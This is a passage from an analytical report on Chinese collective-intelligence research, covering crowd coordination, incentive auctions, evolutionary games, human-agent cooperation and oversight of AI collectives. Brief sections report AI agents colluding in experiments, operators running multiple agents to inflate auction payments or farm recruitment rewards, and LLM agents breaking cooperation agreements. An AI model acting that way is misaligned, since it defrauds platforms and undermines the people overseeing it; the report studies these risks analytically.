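| Structure | What the coordinator can do | Examples | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
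| Single type | There is none | Drivers on an ordinary road | Finishing one's own task efficiently |
| Double layer, for action | Give instructions in special conditions | Intelligent roads, drone fleets, administrative and military groups | Education, reward and punishment |
| Double layer, for knowledge | Arrange contributions, but not command contributors | Knowledge bases, federated learning | Pay according to the work done |
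| Supply and demand cycle | Build and maintain the platform | Online marketplaces | Buyers and sellers motivate one another |

He also treats a whole market economy as a cycle of this last kind, with the government above firms and households. The government guarantees fair dealing through laws and uses "all of the information" to adjust and optimize the market.

Pan's scheme is useful because it shows how much the word "coordinator" can cover. The manager of a knowledge base and a military commander have very different powers, and his "plan execution" and "collaborative action" types mark the two ends of that range. The scheme's weak point is its premise about information. A road operator can plausibly detect every vehicle on a stretch of road, but no government knows everything relevant about an economy, including what people intend to do next. Pan also lists openness, with members free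 to join and leave at any time, as a general feature of crowd intelligence, but soldiers don't have that freedom.

### How did 2,000 people drive one car?

In 2022 a streamer called LinYi let more than 2,000 players on the Chinese video platform Bilibili drive one virtual car together. The players formed two groups by ability and began with random roles. With experience, and without a coordinator assigning roles, one group ended up using only the throttle and the other only the steering, and the car became drivable.

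Wang and Zhang (2024), in *How Collective Intelligence Emerges in a Crowd of People*, tried to explain the success with a model that represents ability as delay. In the simulations, common players see the car's position two seconds late, while elite players see it at once. Elite players can also have more "social power", which lets them issue more commands per round than common players. Everyone has the same driving skill and receives the same reward. Each player learns which control to use, knowing only what a few neighbors have chosen.

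For the theory, Wang and Zhang reduce the car to two errors, one in speed and one in heading. At each time step an error grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on whose command arrives:

| | Delayed command | No command | Timely command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 0.996 | 1.0017 | 0.9997 |
| Heading error | 1.053 | 1.0017 | 0.9897 |

If delayed players steered throughout an 80-step round, the heading error would become about 62 times as large, whereas timely steering would cut it by more than half. The players' division of labor therefore puts the delayed group on the throttle, where delay does no harm and the group can help.

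Since commands arrive partly at random, the factors follow one another at random as well. Engineers call this a Markov jump linear system, meaning one that switches by chance between several simple rules. In this case both errors die out if, for each of them, the average of the squared factors is below 1, with each factor weighted by how often it occurs. From this, Wang and Zhang obtain two conditions. With N₁ common players, N₂ elite players, social power ρ and K steps in a round:

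1. (N₁ + ρN₂) / K ≥ 0.95
2. ρN₂ / N₁ ≥ 11.8%

The first requires enough players to issue a command at nearly every step, and the second requires the elite players' combined power to be at least about an eighth of the common players'.

The simulations involved at most 100 players, who had to get the car past an obstacle that came into view 30 meters ahead. A crowd of 90 common players and ten elite players of power 8 began evenly split between the throttle and the steering, and crashed. It learned to put all the common players on the throttle and all the elite players on the steering, and then drove as well as a single controller with no delay.

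Two other crowds never reached that level. One had the same numbers but an elite power of only 4, and the other had just ten common players. Both satisfy the two conditions (1.63 and 44% for the first, 1.13 and 800% for the second), so keeping errors from growing is evidently not enough for good driving. After more simulations, Wang and Zhang raised the first threshold to 1.25, which explains why the small crowd failed but not why the large one did. They give the second simulated threshold as 1.1%, apparently a mistake for the 11.1% that their boundary line implies. The 11.1% figure itself comes from extending the line to a social power of 1, although they simulated only powers from 4 to 8.

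Their most striking claim is that collective intelligence cannot emerge in a crowd of only elite players. The simulations support this for ten elite players of power up to 8. Thirteen players of power 8 would pass even the stricter threshold, so the problem may simply be too few commands.

The result is also more modest than the phrase "collective intelligence" implies. Wang and Zhang count collective intelligence as present when the crowd does at least as well as one competent controller acting without delay, and they describe that controller's performance as the best the crowd can hope for. The program's definitions, however, require a crowd to exceed any individual. The model covers only the stability of the car, since the number of players is fixed and none leave out of boredom. Wang and Zhang have not themselves run an experiment with people, though they plan to.

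The paper bears on the program's question but does not appear to be a product of the megaproject. Judging by its funding statement, it was supported by one grant from Guangdong province and one from the city of Shenzhen. It offers a useful correction to the emphasis on incentives in task 1.5. In its model, a larger reward cannot make up for a crowd that is too small or whose well-informed members have too little say, so information and influence matter as means of control alongside payments.

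### Who chooses the goal?

If Wang and Zhang's simulation gave players 500 points for hitting the obstacle and deducted 500 for getting past it, instead of the reverse, players could learn their roles in the same way. The two stability conditions would also stay the same, because they concern how well the crowd follows a path, regardless of where the path leads. The crowd would be predictable and guidable even though it crashed on purpose.

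The other work has the same gap. The number 100 in the example of the code reviewers is not in the equation. Li and colleagues leave tasks and rewards to the environment, and Yu and colleagues infer a reward from whatever a group already does. Pan comes closest to an answer by putting the government in charge of maintaining the market, but he does not discuss what happens if the government chooses badly. The ministry wrote of a "global goal" without specifying who sets it.

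The omission is easier to defend for drones than for people, who arrive with goals of their own. Control engineers usually take the target as given, much as the maker of a thermostat leaves the temperature to the owner, and a call for basic theory is not an obvious place to decide who has authority. But when the participants are people, the phrase 目标可引导 ("goal-guidable") could mean leading them toward a goal or changing the goals they have, and the ministry did not say which. When a platform and its workers want different things, "guidable" may only mean that the platform can easily get the workers to do what it wants.

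A collective could meet all three aims even if its members had no way to contest the goal and no accountable person had a way to stop it. Human supervision would have to be provided separately.

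## How does it design incentives for participants?

A platform that relies on volunteers or casual workers doesn't know in advance how many will take part, how hard they will try or what they will want in return. Li and colleagues saw incentives mainly as a way to reduce this uncertainty. In 2017 they argued that the members of a crowd are independent and differ widely, so the timing, strength and cost of crowd intelligence are hard to foresee. They wanted incentive mechanisms that would lead to "predictable crowd intelligent emergence". More than a year later, the science ministry made predictable behavior one of its aims for research on emergence.

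The survey lists four motives that a platform can appeal to: payment, altruism, enjoyment and reputation. Payment is probably the easiest to use, but it also gives people a reason to cheat, especially when they are anonymous. Much of the theory is therefore about making cheating unprofitable.

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Liu and Miao (2016), in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, explain that it appeals to computer scientists because it lets them analyze rewards before building a system. Building the system first and adjusting the rewards after watching how people use it can be impractical for a large platform. However, the analysis is only as good as its assumptions about the participants.

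### What should an auction guarantee?

In a reverse auction, sellers compete to do a job and the lowest bids win. Li and colleagues consider this the best model for crowd platforms, where the platform is the buyer and the participants sell their work. They want four things from it:

- **Truthfulness:** no bidder can do better by bidding something other than their true cost, whatever the others bid.
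- **Individual rationality:** no bidder can expect to lose money by taking part.
- **System efficiency:** the winners are the bidders who create the most value in total. If everyone's work is equally good, these are the people who can do it most cheaply.
- **Computational efficiency:** a computer can find the winners in polynomial time, which roughly means that the calculation stays manageable as the number of bidders grows.

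Suppose a platform wants two reports on street noise. Four people could each supply one, at a cost to themselves of 3, 5, 8 and 9 yuan, and all of them bid honestly. The two lowest bidders win, and the platform pays each of them the first losing bid, 8 yuan. (The figures are illustrative.)

Under this rule, a person's bid decides whether they win but not how much they receive. To win, they must bid less than the second-lowest of the other three bids, and they are paid the amount of that second-lowest bid.

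| Person's cost (yuan) | Second-lowest bid among the others | Result of an honest bid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Wins and receives 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | Wins and receives 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | Loses | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | Loses | 0 |

Nobody gains by being the only one to misstate their cost. The person with a cost of 3 gains nothing by bidding 7, because the payment stays at 8, and by bidding 10 they would lose the job and a profit of 5 yuan. The person with a cost of 5 also gains nothing by bidding higher. The person with a cost of 8 could win by bidding 4, but they would be paid only 5, the first losing bid, and lose 3 yuan on the job. The person with a cost of 9 would lose 4 yuan in the same way.

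The auction meets the other requirements too. Nobody loses money, no other pair could do the work for less than 8 yuan in total, and sorting four numbers is easy. But to get honest bids, the platform pays 16 yuan for work that costs the winners 8. Paying each winner their own bid might save little, because the person with a cost of 3 would then do better to bid just under 8.

This payment rule goes back to the economist William Vickrey. Li and colleagues describe its general form, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, as a recent proposal, although they cite a 1961 paper for it.

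Choosing the winners is harder to compute when people bid for bundles of tasks. In one design in the survey, by Feng and colleagues, finding the best set of winners is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Their algorithm guarantees a result within a factor of 1 + ln n of the best, where n is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks the factor is about 5.6, which is a rather loose guarantee.

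### What if the bidders cooperate?

The argument for honest bidding assumes that only one person changes their bid. Suppose instead that the person with a cost of 8 agrees with the winners to bid 12. The bids are now 3, 5, 9 and 12, so the first losing bid is 9. The same two people win, but the platform pays 18 yuan instead of 16.

The two winners can share the extra 2 yuan with the third person, whose false bid made it possible. If each winner passes on half a yuan, all three are better off. The false bid cost the third person nothing, since an honest bid would have lost anyway.

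The auction is still truthful by Li and colleagues' definition, because a bidder gains nothing from bidding 12 without the side payment. None of their four requirements protects a platform against bidders who collude. A maximum price would limit the damage, but the platform would need to know roughly what the work should cost in order to set one, and it held the auction partly to learn that.

### Keeping the losers in the market

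If the platform repeats the auction every day, the people with costs of 8 and 9 yuan will keep losing and may leave. The remaining two would then have no competition and could ask for much more. Lee and Hoh addressed this problem in 2010 with a design that Li and colleagues describe in their survey. It gives people who lost the previous round a participation credit:

competing bid = real bid − credit

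Suppose the credit is 4 yuan and the real bids are again 3, 5, 8 and 9. The credit lowers the last two competing bids to 4 and 5, so the people who bid 3 and 8 win. The platform still pays them their real bids. It spends 11 yuan instead of the 8 it would have spent without credits, and in return it keeps a third bidder interested.

Because winners are paid what they bid, this design no longer ensures truthful bidding, and people can gain by bidding above their cost. The person with a cost of 8 could bid 8.90, which counts as 4.90 against other bids, and still win. Li and colleagues credit a later design, by Yang and colleagues in 2012, with restoring truthfulness.

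Other auctions in the survey suit different conditions:

- In an online auction, people arrive one at a time and the platform must accept or reject each of them at once. If it has already hired people at 8 and 9 yuan, it can't go back when someone offers to work for 3. Researchers compare the result with what a platform could have achieved by seeing every bid in advance.
- In an all-pay auction, everyone does the work but only the largest contribution wins the prize. Some people would rather have a smaller, safer reward, so Luo and colleagues made their design allow for dislike of risk and tied the prize to the size of the winning contribution.
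- A double auction has several buyers as well as several sellers. Yang and colleagues used one in 2013 for location privacy. A phone user can hide among other users nearby if enough of them join in, and the auction pays them for doing so.

### Paying for good answers

"Truthfulness" in these auctions refers only to costs, so a person who honestly bids 3 yuan can still invent the noise report. Li and colleagues treat the quality of the work as a separate research problem, though one auction in their survey scores each bid on both price and factors such as the accuracy of the reported location and the user's credibility.

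Two of the systems that Liu and Miao review check answers in other ways. reCAPTCHA, which used website visitors to transcribe old books, showed each visitor two distorted words, one with a known answer. If the visitor typed that word correctly, the system treated the other answer as correct too. According to Liu and Miao, the transcriptions were more than 99% accurate. In the ESP Game, two strangers saw the same image and scored points when they typed the same label. They couldn't communicate, so their best chance of agreeing was to describe what they saw.

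Rewarding agreement works poorly when a crowd has to make difficult predictions. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modeled a group predicting an outcome that depends on many factors. Each group member looks at one factor and votes based on it, and members gradually copy those who earn more. A fixed reward for every correct prediction led almost everyone to look at the most important factor.

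Splitting a fixed sum among the members who were right, roughly as prediction markets do, worked better. But with 10,000 factors, members ignored about 90% of them and the group was right only about 65% of the time. Spreading members evenly across the factors raised accuracy to about 80%. A third rule paid members for a correct prediction only when fewer than half of the others were right, and raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

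Mann and Helbing, then at the University of Leeds and ETH Zurich, simulated this group rather than testing the rules on people. Their rule also needs someone to establish the right answer later, which is possible for a company's profits but not for matters of taste. The market result is a warning for anyone who designs auctions for crowds, because a plausible incentive did worse than telling members where to look.

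### Reputation, privileges and badges

Many crowds work for little or no money. Li and colleagues cite a survey of open-source developers in which 53.2% gave social or community reasons for taking part, such as sharing knowledge and skills. A platform can offer such people status in the community.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, uses points as incentives. In Liu and Miao's account, users gained five points for each vote in favor of their question and lost two for each vote against it. More points unlock privileges, such as editing other people's posts. Badges reward particular achievements, and a question with more than 10,000 views earned a gold badge.

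By 2017, according to Li and colleagues, the site had more than 6.4 million registered users, over 92% of questions received an answer, and the first answer took about 11 minutes. They attribute its success mainly to the incentives. They say similar sites did much worse, but those sites differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the points.

Points can also reward quantity over quality. Yahoo! Answers gave five points for any answer and ten more if it was chosen as the best. Ten hasty answers therefore earned at least 50 points, while three chosen as the best earned 45.

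Li and colleagues report a more basic limit, which is that Stack Overflow contributors may reach a plateau and take part less once they have earned enough reputation. This would make sense if people want points partly for the privileges, because someone who already has the privileges gains little from another hundred points. The incentive can therefore weaken for the most experienced contributors, whom a community most needs to keep. Li and colleagues conclude that platforms also need to find out what motivates people from within.

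Wu and colleagues propose that China's open-source AI communities record each contribution, establish who has rights to it and reward contributors with equity. A share can gain value as a project grows, so it may keep people interested longer than a badge would. But Wu and colleagues do not explain who would issue the shares or how to compare a small repair with a new design. Like other payments, equity might discourage some volunteers.

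### Incentives for sharing what a model learns

Wu and colleagues name incentives and privacy protection as the two core mechanisms of federated learning, in which participants train a model together without sharing their raw data. The incentives are meant to keep participants supplying computing power and model parameters.

Good will may not be enough to get participants to contribute. Suppose three hospitals train a diagnostic model together. Contributing costs a hospital 6 units of money, and each contribution improves the model by an amount worth 4 to every hospital. If all three contribute, each gains 12 and pays 6, for a net gain of 6. But if one drops out while the other two contribute, it still gains 8 and pays nothing. If every hospital reasons this way, none of them contributes or gains anything.

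A payment of slightly more than 2 units per contribution would make contributing worthwhile, and the system could fund it by charging every hospital that uses the model. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a contribution, since a hospital could send useless parameters and collect the payment.

Privacy protection makes careless contributions harder to detect. Wu and colleagues recommend encryption, which lets the system process the parameters without reading them, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an attacker can't infer the private data. More noise makes it harder to tell a careless contribution from a protected one. They also expect some future systems to work without a central server, which would leave no obvious party to judge contributions. They do not discuss the conflict between privacy protection and incentives, and they offer no payment rule.

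### What do evolutionary games add?

The hospitals face a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each does better by not cooperating. Evolutionary game theory studies such dilemmas in large populations, where participants usually copy others who seem to be doing better instead of calculating the best bid or contribution. Wang Long, Sun Ketian and colleagues (2026) connect the theory to collective intelligence in their title, *群体智能研究的演化博弈方法* ("Evolutionary Game-theoretic Approach to Collective Intelligence"). One of them, Chen Xiaojie, also co-wrote a detailed model of how an institution might pay for cooperation.

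*Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang Shengxian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b. An institution rewards cooperators and fines defectors. The reward and the fine add up to u, so a person who switches from defecting to cooperating loses c but gains u. If people see one another's earnings correctly, cooperation spreads when u is greater than c and dies out when u is smaller. Such a rule could apply to pollution quotas or to the rewards that Wu and colleagues propose for drivers who avoid busy roads.

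The cheapest incentive turns out to be exactly 2c. Cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to u − c, so a small incentive has to run for a long time. Wang Shengxian and colleagues measure cost by adding up the square of the spending over time, which makes the total proportional to

u² / (u − c)

With c = 1, this is 12.1 for an incentive of 1.1, 4.5 for 1.5, 4.0 for 2 and about 4.2 for 2.5. The result depends heavily on squaring u. If the institution cared only about the total amount spent, the formula would be u / (u − c), which keeps falling as u rises, so the best policy would be the largest incentive it could offer.

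Wang Shengxian and colleagues then allow for people misjudging what others earn. By their formula, if cooperators and defectors both overestimate the other side's earnings by half, the cost of incentives falls by a fifth, because people react more strongly to differences and copy one another faster. If both underestimate by half, the cost rises by a third.

If cooperators and defectors misjudge each other's earnings by different amounts, the outcome can change as well as the cost. With b = 2, c = 1 and an incentive of 0.8, split evenly between reward and fine, cooperation would die out if nobody made mistakes. If cooperators underestimate defectors' earnings by 50% and defectors underestimate cooperators' by 10%, cooperation spreads, but only if more than 67.5% of people already cooperate.

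These results come from proofs and simulations of 100 identical participants. The institution can tell who cooperated and has to know how large the mistakes are to choose the best incentive, but a platform would rarely know all of this.

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) instead use members of the group to provide the incentive. They scatter bots through a simulated social network to reward neighbors who cooperate and withhold the reward from those who don't. In their main example, each member has four neighbors and the benefit of cooperation is 3.5 times its cost. They calculate that cooperation then becomes more common than defection in the long run once bots make up about 5% of the network.

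Even bots that do nothing have this effect when they make up about 17% of the network, because they keep some cooperators and defectors apart. Cooperation peaks when bots make up 40% to 50%, then falls as they separate cooperators from one another. So a platform might need only a few bots to shift people toward cooperation, but many more to maximize it. Fu and colleagues give their bots a fixed rule and no interests of their own, so their theory covers how machines can motivate people but leaves open how to motivate the machines.

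### Do people respond to AI agents as they do to people?

In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that incentives for open-source communities that mix people and AI assistants still needed research. The closest Chinese studies since then are about cooperation in simple games.

In *Asymmetric interaction preference induces cooperation in human-agent hybrid game* (2024), Jia, Dai and colleagues from Tsinghua University and Northwestern Polytechnical University modeled a mixed population of simulated humans and simulated agents, in which members prefer some partners to others. In the journal version (2025), they report that treating humans and agents differently made cooperation more common. Agents with a strong preference for dealing with humans formed highly cooperative clusters. Letting agents identify their opponents also reduced problems among the agents.

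In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), Wang Zhen, Song and colleagues tested 1,152 people. The team included researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person version of the hospitals' problem, either with one another or with agents built on large language models. They knew whether their partner was a person or an agent, and they had a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and often promised to cooperate.

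The agents had one of three personas. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their partner, "selfish" agents looked after themselves, and "fair" agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and significantly less with the other two kinds. The difference also appeared in how often each side broke an agreement to cooperate:

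| Partner | Partner broke the agreement | Person broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% |

So an agent that always kept its word did worse than one that sometimes broke it. Wang Zhen and colleagues found that the best predictor of participants' behavior was how many others they expected to cooperate. Those who played with fair agents guessed that 53.6% of other participants would cooperate, compared with 38.6% among those who played with cooperative agents. The personas also differed in other ways, including how they wrote their messages, so the result doesn't show that an agent should break promises on purpose.

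*人类与人工智能在社会互动中合作行为的异同与挑战* (Yao, Shan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology, reviews research on how people cooperate with each other and with AI. It recommends AI systems that can explain their decisions and adjust to feedback during an interaction. It also recommends that researchers check results across cultures, which would be useful because a norm of fairness in one country may not hold in another.

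### Which assumptions may fail for AI agents?

The auction theorems assume that bidders know their own costs, that the platform doesn't, and that the costs stay the same during the auction. An AI agent's main cost for a noise report may be computing, which can change if a supplier changes its prices or the job takes more steps than expected. If most agents run on the same commercial model, their costs may also be similar and easy to look up, so the platform could offer a fixed price instead of running an auction.

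A fixed price also helps against collusion. If the platform offers 8 yuan to the first two agents that accept, agents gain nothing by agreeing to bid 12. The platform may hire someone more expensive than necessary, and it has to choose the price well. But AI agents have colluded in experiments, and an operator can run many copies that communicate quickly and easily, so a fixed price may be worth these drawbacks for some tasks.

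Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that auctions don't depend on who the bidders are, since crowd platforms often recruit anonymous people. But a company that runs more than one agent can manipulate such an auction without an accomplice or a side payment. If it runs both the agent with a cost of 3 and the agent with a cost of 8, it can bid 12 for the second and raise the payment it receives for the first from 8 to 9.

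Rewards for recruitment are even easier to exploit. In 2009 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won an American contest to find ten red balloons, locating them all in less than nine hours, by also rewarding people who recruited others. If such a scheme pays 200 yuan to the finder and 100 to the finder's recruiter, someone can collect all 300 by recruiting a second account of their own and reporting the balloon from it. Unless the platform stops it, a program can do this with thousands of accounts, far more than a person could manage.

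The literature offers partial answers. Jia and colleagues' agents do better when they can recognize their opponents, and Wu and colleagues suggest using blockchain records and automatic contracts to prevent fraud on platforms. Such records show what an account has done but not who owns it, so a platform would also need some way to tie agents to accountable people or companies.

The most doubtful assumption is that the designer understands how participants respond to rewards. Wang Zhen and colleagues gave agents different personas in the same game, and the share of agreements that the agents broke ranged from zero to 71.7%. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may therefore influence it more than whoever sets its rewards. An auctioneer can assume that a human bidder prefers 8 yuan to 5, but an agent has no use for money unless its training or its operator gives it one.

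Evolutionary models that assume copying have a similar weakness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) covers an alternative in which participants learn from their own rewards. This is closer to how developers train many AI systems, but a platform usually doesn't know what rewards shaped someone else's agent. It can still try several payment rules on the agents and keep adjusting the rules, much as Yao and colleagues recommend. But then the platform has to build the system before it can find out how the agents behave, which is the drawback of trial and error that Liu and Miao hoped to avoid with theory.

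## Who oversees the collective, and who answers for it?

A platform steers its participants when it changes its payment rules to get better work from them. Oversight, by contrast, is the ability of accountable people to see what the whole collective is doing, correct it and stop it. It must cover the platform as well as the participants.

Chinese crowd intelligence researchers have written a great deal about steering collectives. Their most developed account of authority comes from their work on open-source software, where they mainly wanted to explain how volunteers produce good code.

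### Authority in open-source projects

Li and colleagues observed in 2017 that successful open-source communities usually have a loose hierarchy. They describe five roles, layered like an onion. The project leader sets the direction, and core members guide and coordinate the work. Active contributors do most of the development. Peripheral contributors occasionally submit a fix or report a bug, and the outer layer consists of users and readers who have not contributed directly.

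The Apache Software Foundation adds another hierarchy above its projects. The foundation's members elect a board of directors, which appoints officers and creates a management committee for each project. Each committee runs its project independently and decides on releases, but reports to the board periodically. Each project also elects committers, who may change the official code. People earn these positions through sustained contributions.

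The core and the periphery work under different rules, which *Crowd-intelligence-based software development method and practices* (Wang Tao, Yin and colleagues, 2020) calls strong and loose organization. The team is from the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, and its grant number begins with the same code as Xiao's megaproject grant.

| | Core team (strong organization) | Periphery (loose organization) |
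|---|---|---|
| Target | Set in detail | Left open |
| Standard for judging work | How well it fits the overall plan | How far it exceeds what one would expect of an individual |
| Form of the rules | What members may do | What members may not do |

The last row matters most for oversight. A volunteer may do anything that nobody has forbidden, which is reasonable when the worst result is bad code that the core team rejects. The same default would be riskier for an AI agent with access to bank accounts or machinery, because it might take a harmful action that nobody had thought to forbid.

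The two groups meet when someone proposes a change. Wang Huaimin describes the usual procedure in *群智范式，软件开发的范式变革* (2023), a newspaper article on what he calls the crowd intelligence paradigm. He also co-wrote the 2017 survey and the 2024 strategy study.

1. A volunteer makes a personal copy of the project, known as a fork, and edits it. The official version stays as it was.
2. The volunteer sends a pull request, which asks the core team to merge the edited code.
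3. The core team reviews the code and merges it if it meets the project's standards.
4. The core team releases a new version at a suitable milestone. Users try it, report faults and ask for new features.

This procedure lets the core team see a change before it takes effect, send it back for correction or refuse to release it. The team therefore has full oversight of at least the contributors.

It also addresses who sets the "global goal" for crowds, a question the science ministry left open when it used that phrase. Wang Huaimin's motto is "macro evolution, micro refinement" (宏观演化，微观求精). He accepts that nobody can plan what a project will become in the long run, and he wants contributors on the periphery to supply ideas freely. But at each stage, the core team chooses the milestone and directs the work toward it.

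### How far does the model reach?

Some decisions are much easier to review than others. Wang Tao and colleagues sort software tasks by how clearly people can state the problem. In regression testing, which checks that old functions still work after a change, both the method and the right result are known. In repairing a defect, the method is open, but a reviewer can test whether the repair works. When people are still working out what the software should do, no test exists, so they have to talk until they understand each other. A core team can therefore reject a faulty repair on the evidence, but it can rely only on its own authority when it rejects an unwelcome idea.

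Earned authority can also depend on social connections and money, not only merit. Li and colleagues cite research on GitHub, the largest platform for such projects, which found that the strength of a contributor's social connection to a project's managers is an important factor in how the managers evaluate the contribution. Wang Tao and colleagues add that companies increasingly lead open-source projects by assigning full-time employees to them. A company with 20 paid developers will build up contributions faster than a volunteer working on weekends, so rights earned by contributing may end up with whoever can pay for the most contributions.

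The evidence for the model is mostly about output. Li and colleagues report that Apache's hierarchy directly influenced code production. Wang Tao's team tested its own platform, Trustie, in more than 20 large projects at the software company Neusoft. The team reports large improvements in code reuse, efficiency and quality but gives no figures. Neither result shows how often reviewers catch a dangerous change.

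Code can also wait for review, unlike the actions of many other collectives. A pull request does no harm while it sits in a queue for a week. A vehicle that brakes or an agent that places an order has acted before anyone can review the decision, and the problem is more serious for an armed swarm. In such cases, people can approve the rules in advance or inspect the record afterwards, but they cannot review each action.

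Even in software, a core team cannot fully stop an open-source project. Open-source licenses allow anyone to copy, modify and distribute the code, so the team can withdraw its own version but not other people's copies.

### Software that manages people

Li and colleagues also propose that AI should act as the crowd's organizer and mediator. Software would assign people their work and evaluate the results, whereas at Apache experienced people judge newcomers.

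The Dawid-Skene model, a common method in their survey, can rate workers without an answer key. If workers are labeling pictures, the software first assigns each picture a provisional label, for instance by majority vote. It then estimates each worker's reliability from how well their labels match the provisional ones, revises those labels by giving reliable workers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

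Suppose it concludes that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first worker thinks a picture shows a cat, and the other two think it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the software compares:

- cat: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- no cat: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of a cat is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so one worker outvotes two. (The figures are illustrative.)

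This is often better than counting votes, but the model assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If nine workers have learned the same wrong rule and a tenth applies the right one, the software will probably rate the tenth as unreliable. A related method by Dekel and Shamir trains a classifier on everyone's labels, then trains a new one without the workers whose labels differed too much from the first classifier's. Someone who checks only the final classifier would not learn that any workers had disagreed.

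A bad rating can limit which tasks a worker is offered later. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers and the people who post tasks are anonymous, but Amazon gives each worker an ID that links their answers. People who post tasks can then restrict those tasks to workers with a good record. None of the rating methods in the survey includes a step for workers to contest the result. Open-source contributors have more recourse because they know which team rejected their code and can argue with it or copy the project and continue alone.

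In 2024, Wu and colleagues described a mixed approach to open-source software, with people at the center and tools to assist them. This is a sensible compromise, but AI assistants may upset it. Suppose a project has five reviewers who can together check 60 changes a day. If assistants raise the number of proposed changes to 300 a day, the reviewers must leave 240 unread, spend a fifth of the time on each, or let software do most of the checking. Recommending the best reviewer for each change distributes the work better but does not add reviewers. A project could therefore still require people to approve every merge while software makes most of the judgments.

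A limit on submissions would protect the reviewers' time. A project could make an AI assistant, or its owner, earn the right to submit more, as human contributors earn their permissions. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this option.

### The person in the loop

The science ministry (科技部) came closest to asking for oversight in 2018, in task 1.6 on the human in the loop. It hoped to prevent loss of control by tightly coupling human judgment with machine intelligence.

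The task was to develop models of the work, the environment and human behavior for uncertain, fragile and open conditions, along with ways to evaluate the combined intelligence. The goal was two-way cooperation between person and machine that is "convergent" (可收敛), which presumably means that the exchange settles on a solution.

The person in this loop is a component with abilities the machine lacks, and the machine needs a model of that person to work with them. A supervisor, by contrast, may need to end the exchange from outside, even when the person and the machine agree, because they can agree on a mistake. The ministry did not mention any such right to interrupt.

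The ministry (科技部) was more specific in 2020. Task 2.3 dealt with cars that a human driver and an automated system control together. The ministry wanted both to be in the loop at the same time and to share the authority to drive (共享驾驶权). The car would have to monitor the driver, work out what they intend and reach the same understanding of the traffic as they have. The ministry also wanted the system to be able to explain its decisions.

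Applicants had to propose and verify indicators for several points:

- how accurately the system perceives the driver's behavior, estimates their state and predicts their intentions
- how it limits driving behavior in normal conditions, and how often it gives feedback
- how quickly it can recalculate, in an emergency, who has control and what to do if something fails

The last of these is the most concrete treatment of a handover in the ministry's calls. Speed matters because a car at 108 km/h travels 3 meters between updates if its system recalculates every tenth of a second, and 30 meters if it recalculates every second. But the ministry set no maximum time. It set a number only for drivers' ratings of how predictable the system felt and how satisfied they were, which had to average at least 8 out of 10. Those ratings could miss rare failures, since drivers may well be satisfied with a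 car that fails badly once in a hundred thousand trips.

The ministry also did not say whether the driver or the car should prevail when they disagree. It asked applicants for a method of allocation, which left that choice to them. One could argue for the driver, who can be held to account, or for the car, which reacts faster and does not fall asleep.

The answer would be hard to extend to a collective anyway, because a driver can take the wheel of one car but nobody can take the wheel of a thousand. Pan Yunhe's intelligent road deals with this by giving the road authority over the vehicles in special conditions. That may well clear a jam, but individual drivers would then have the least control in an emergency, and oversight would depend entirely on who can overrule the road.

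### What do Chinese principles and rules require?

Outside the grant calls, Chinese authorities have addressed control and responsibility for AI in general. In June 2019, a national expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles for responsible AI. Under "safe and controllable" (安全可控), the committee wanted AI systems to gradually become auditable, supervisable and traceable. Under "shared responsibility" (共担责任), it called for an accountability mechanism that makes clear what developers, users and the people who receive AI services are each responsible for.

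Wu Wenjun, the lead author of the 2024 crowd intelligence study, knew this debate well. In 2020 he published a survey with Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, which covers the country's ethical guidelines and its projects to develop AI governance technology. It is a little surprising, then, that the 2024 study has so little on supervision. Its recommendations concern open-source communities, smart cities and unmanned swarms, and none of them assigns anyone to oversee a collective. Wu and colleagues do suggest that open-source communities help large models with value alignment, which means making a model's behavior fit human values, but they give nobody the task of correcting the communities.

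In September 2021, the same expert committee published ethical norms that are more definite about human control. Under the norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The norms also leave ultimate responsibility with humans.

These rights are harder to apply to a federated learning network without a central server than to a chatbot, because each participant can leave the network but none can halt it. Similarly, a driver who closes a navigation app can still get stuck in traffic that the app has redirected. To protect such people, someone would need the power to stop the whole system and enough visibility into it to know when to do so, which creates a risk of surveillance.

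The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies first published in 2024, is more technical. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the government issued version 3.0 in Jinan on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. As the headline indicates, the framework now covers the risks of AI agents.

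In June 2026 China adopted its first national standard on how AI agents connect, which includes a unified identity system for them, as the journalist Ann Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The standard is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. Cao calls it a guideline, which suggests that companies can choose whether to follow it.

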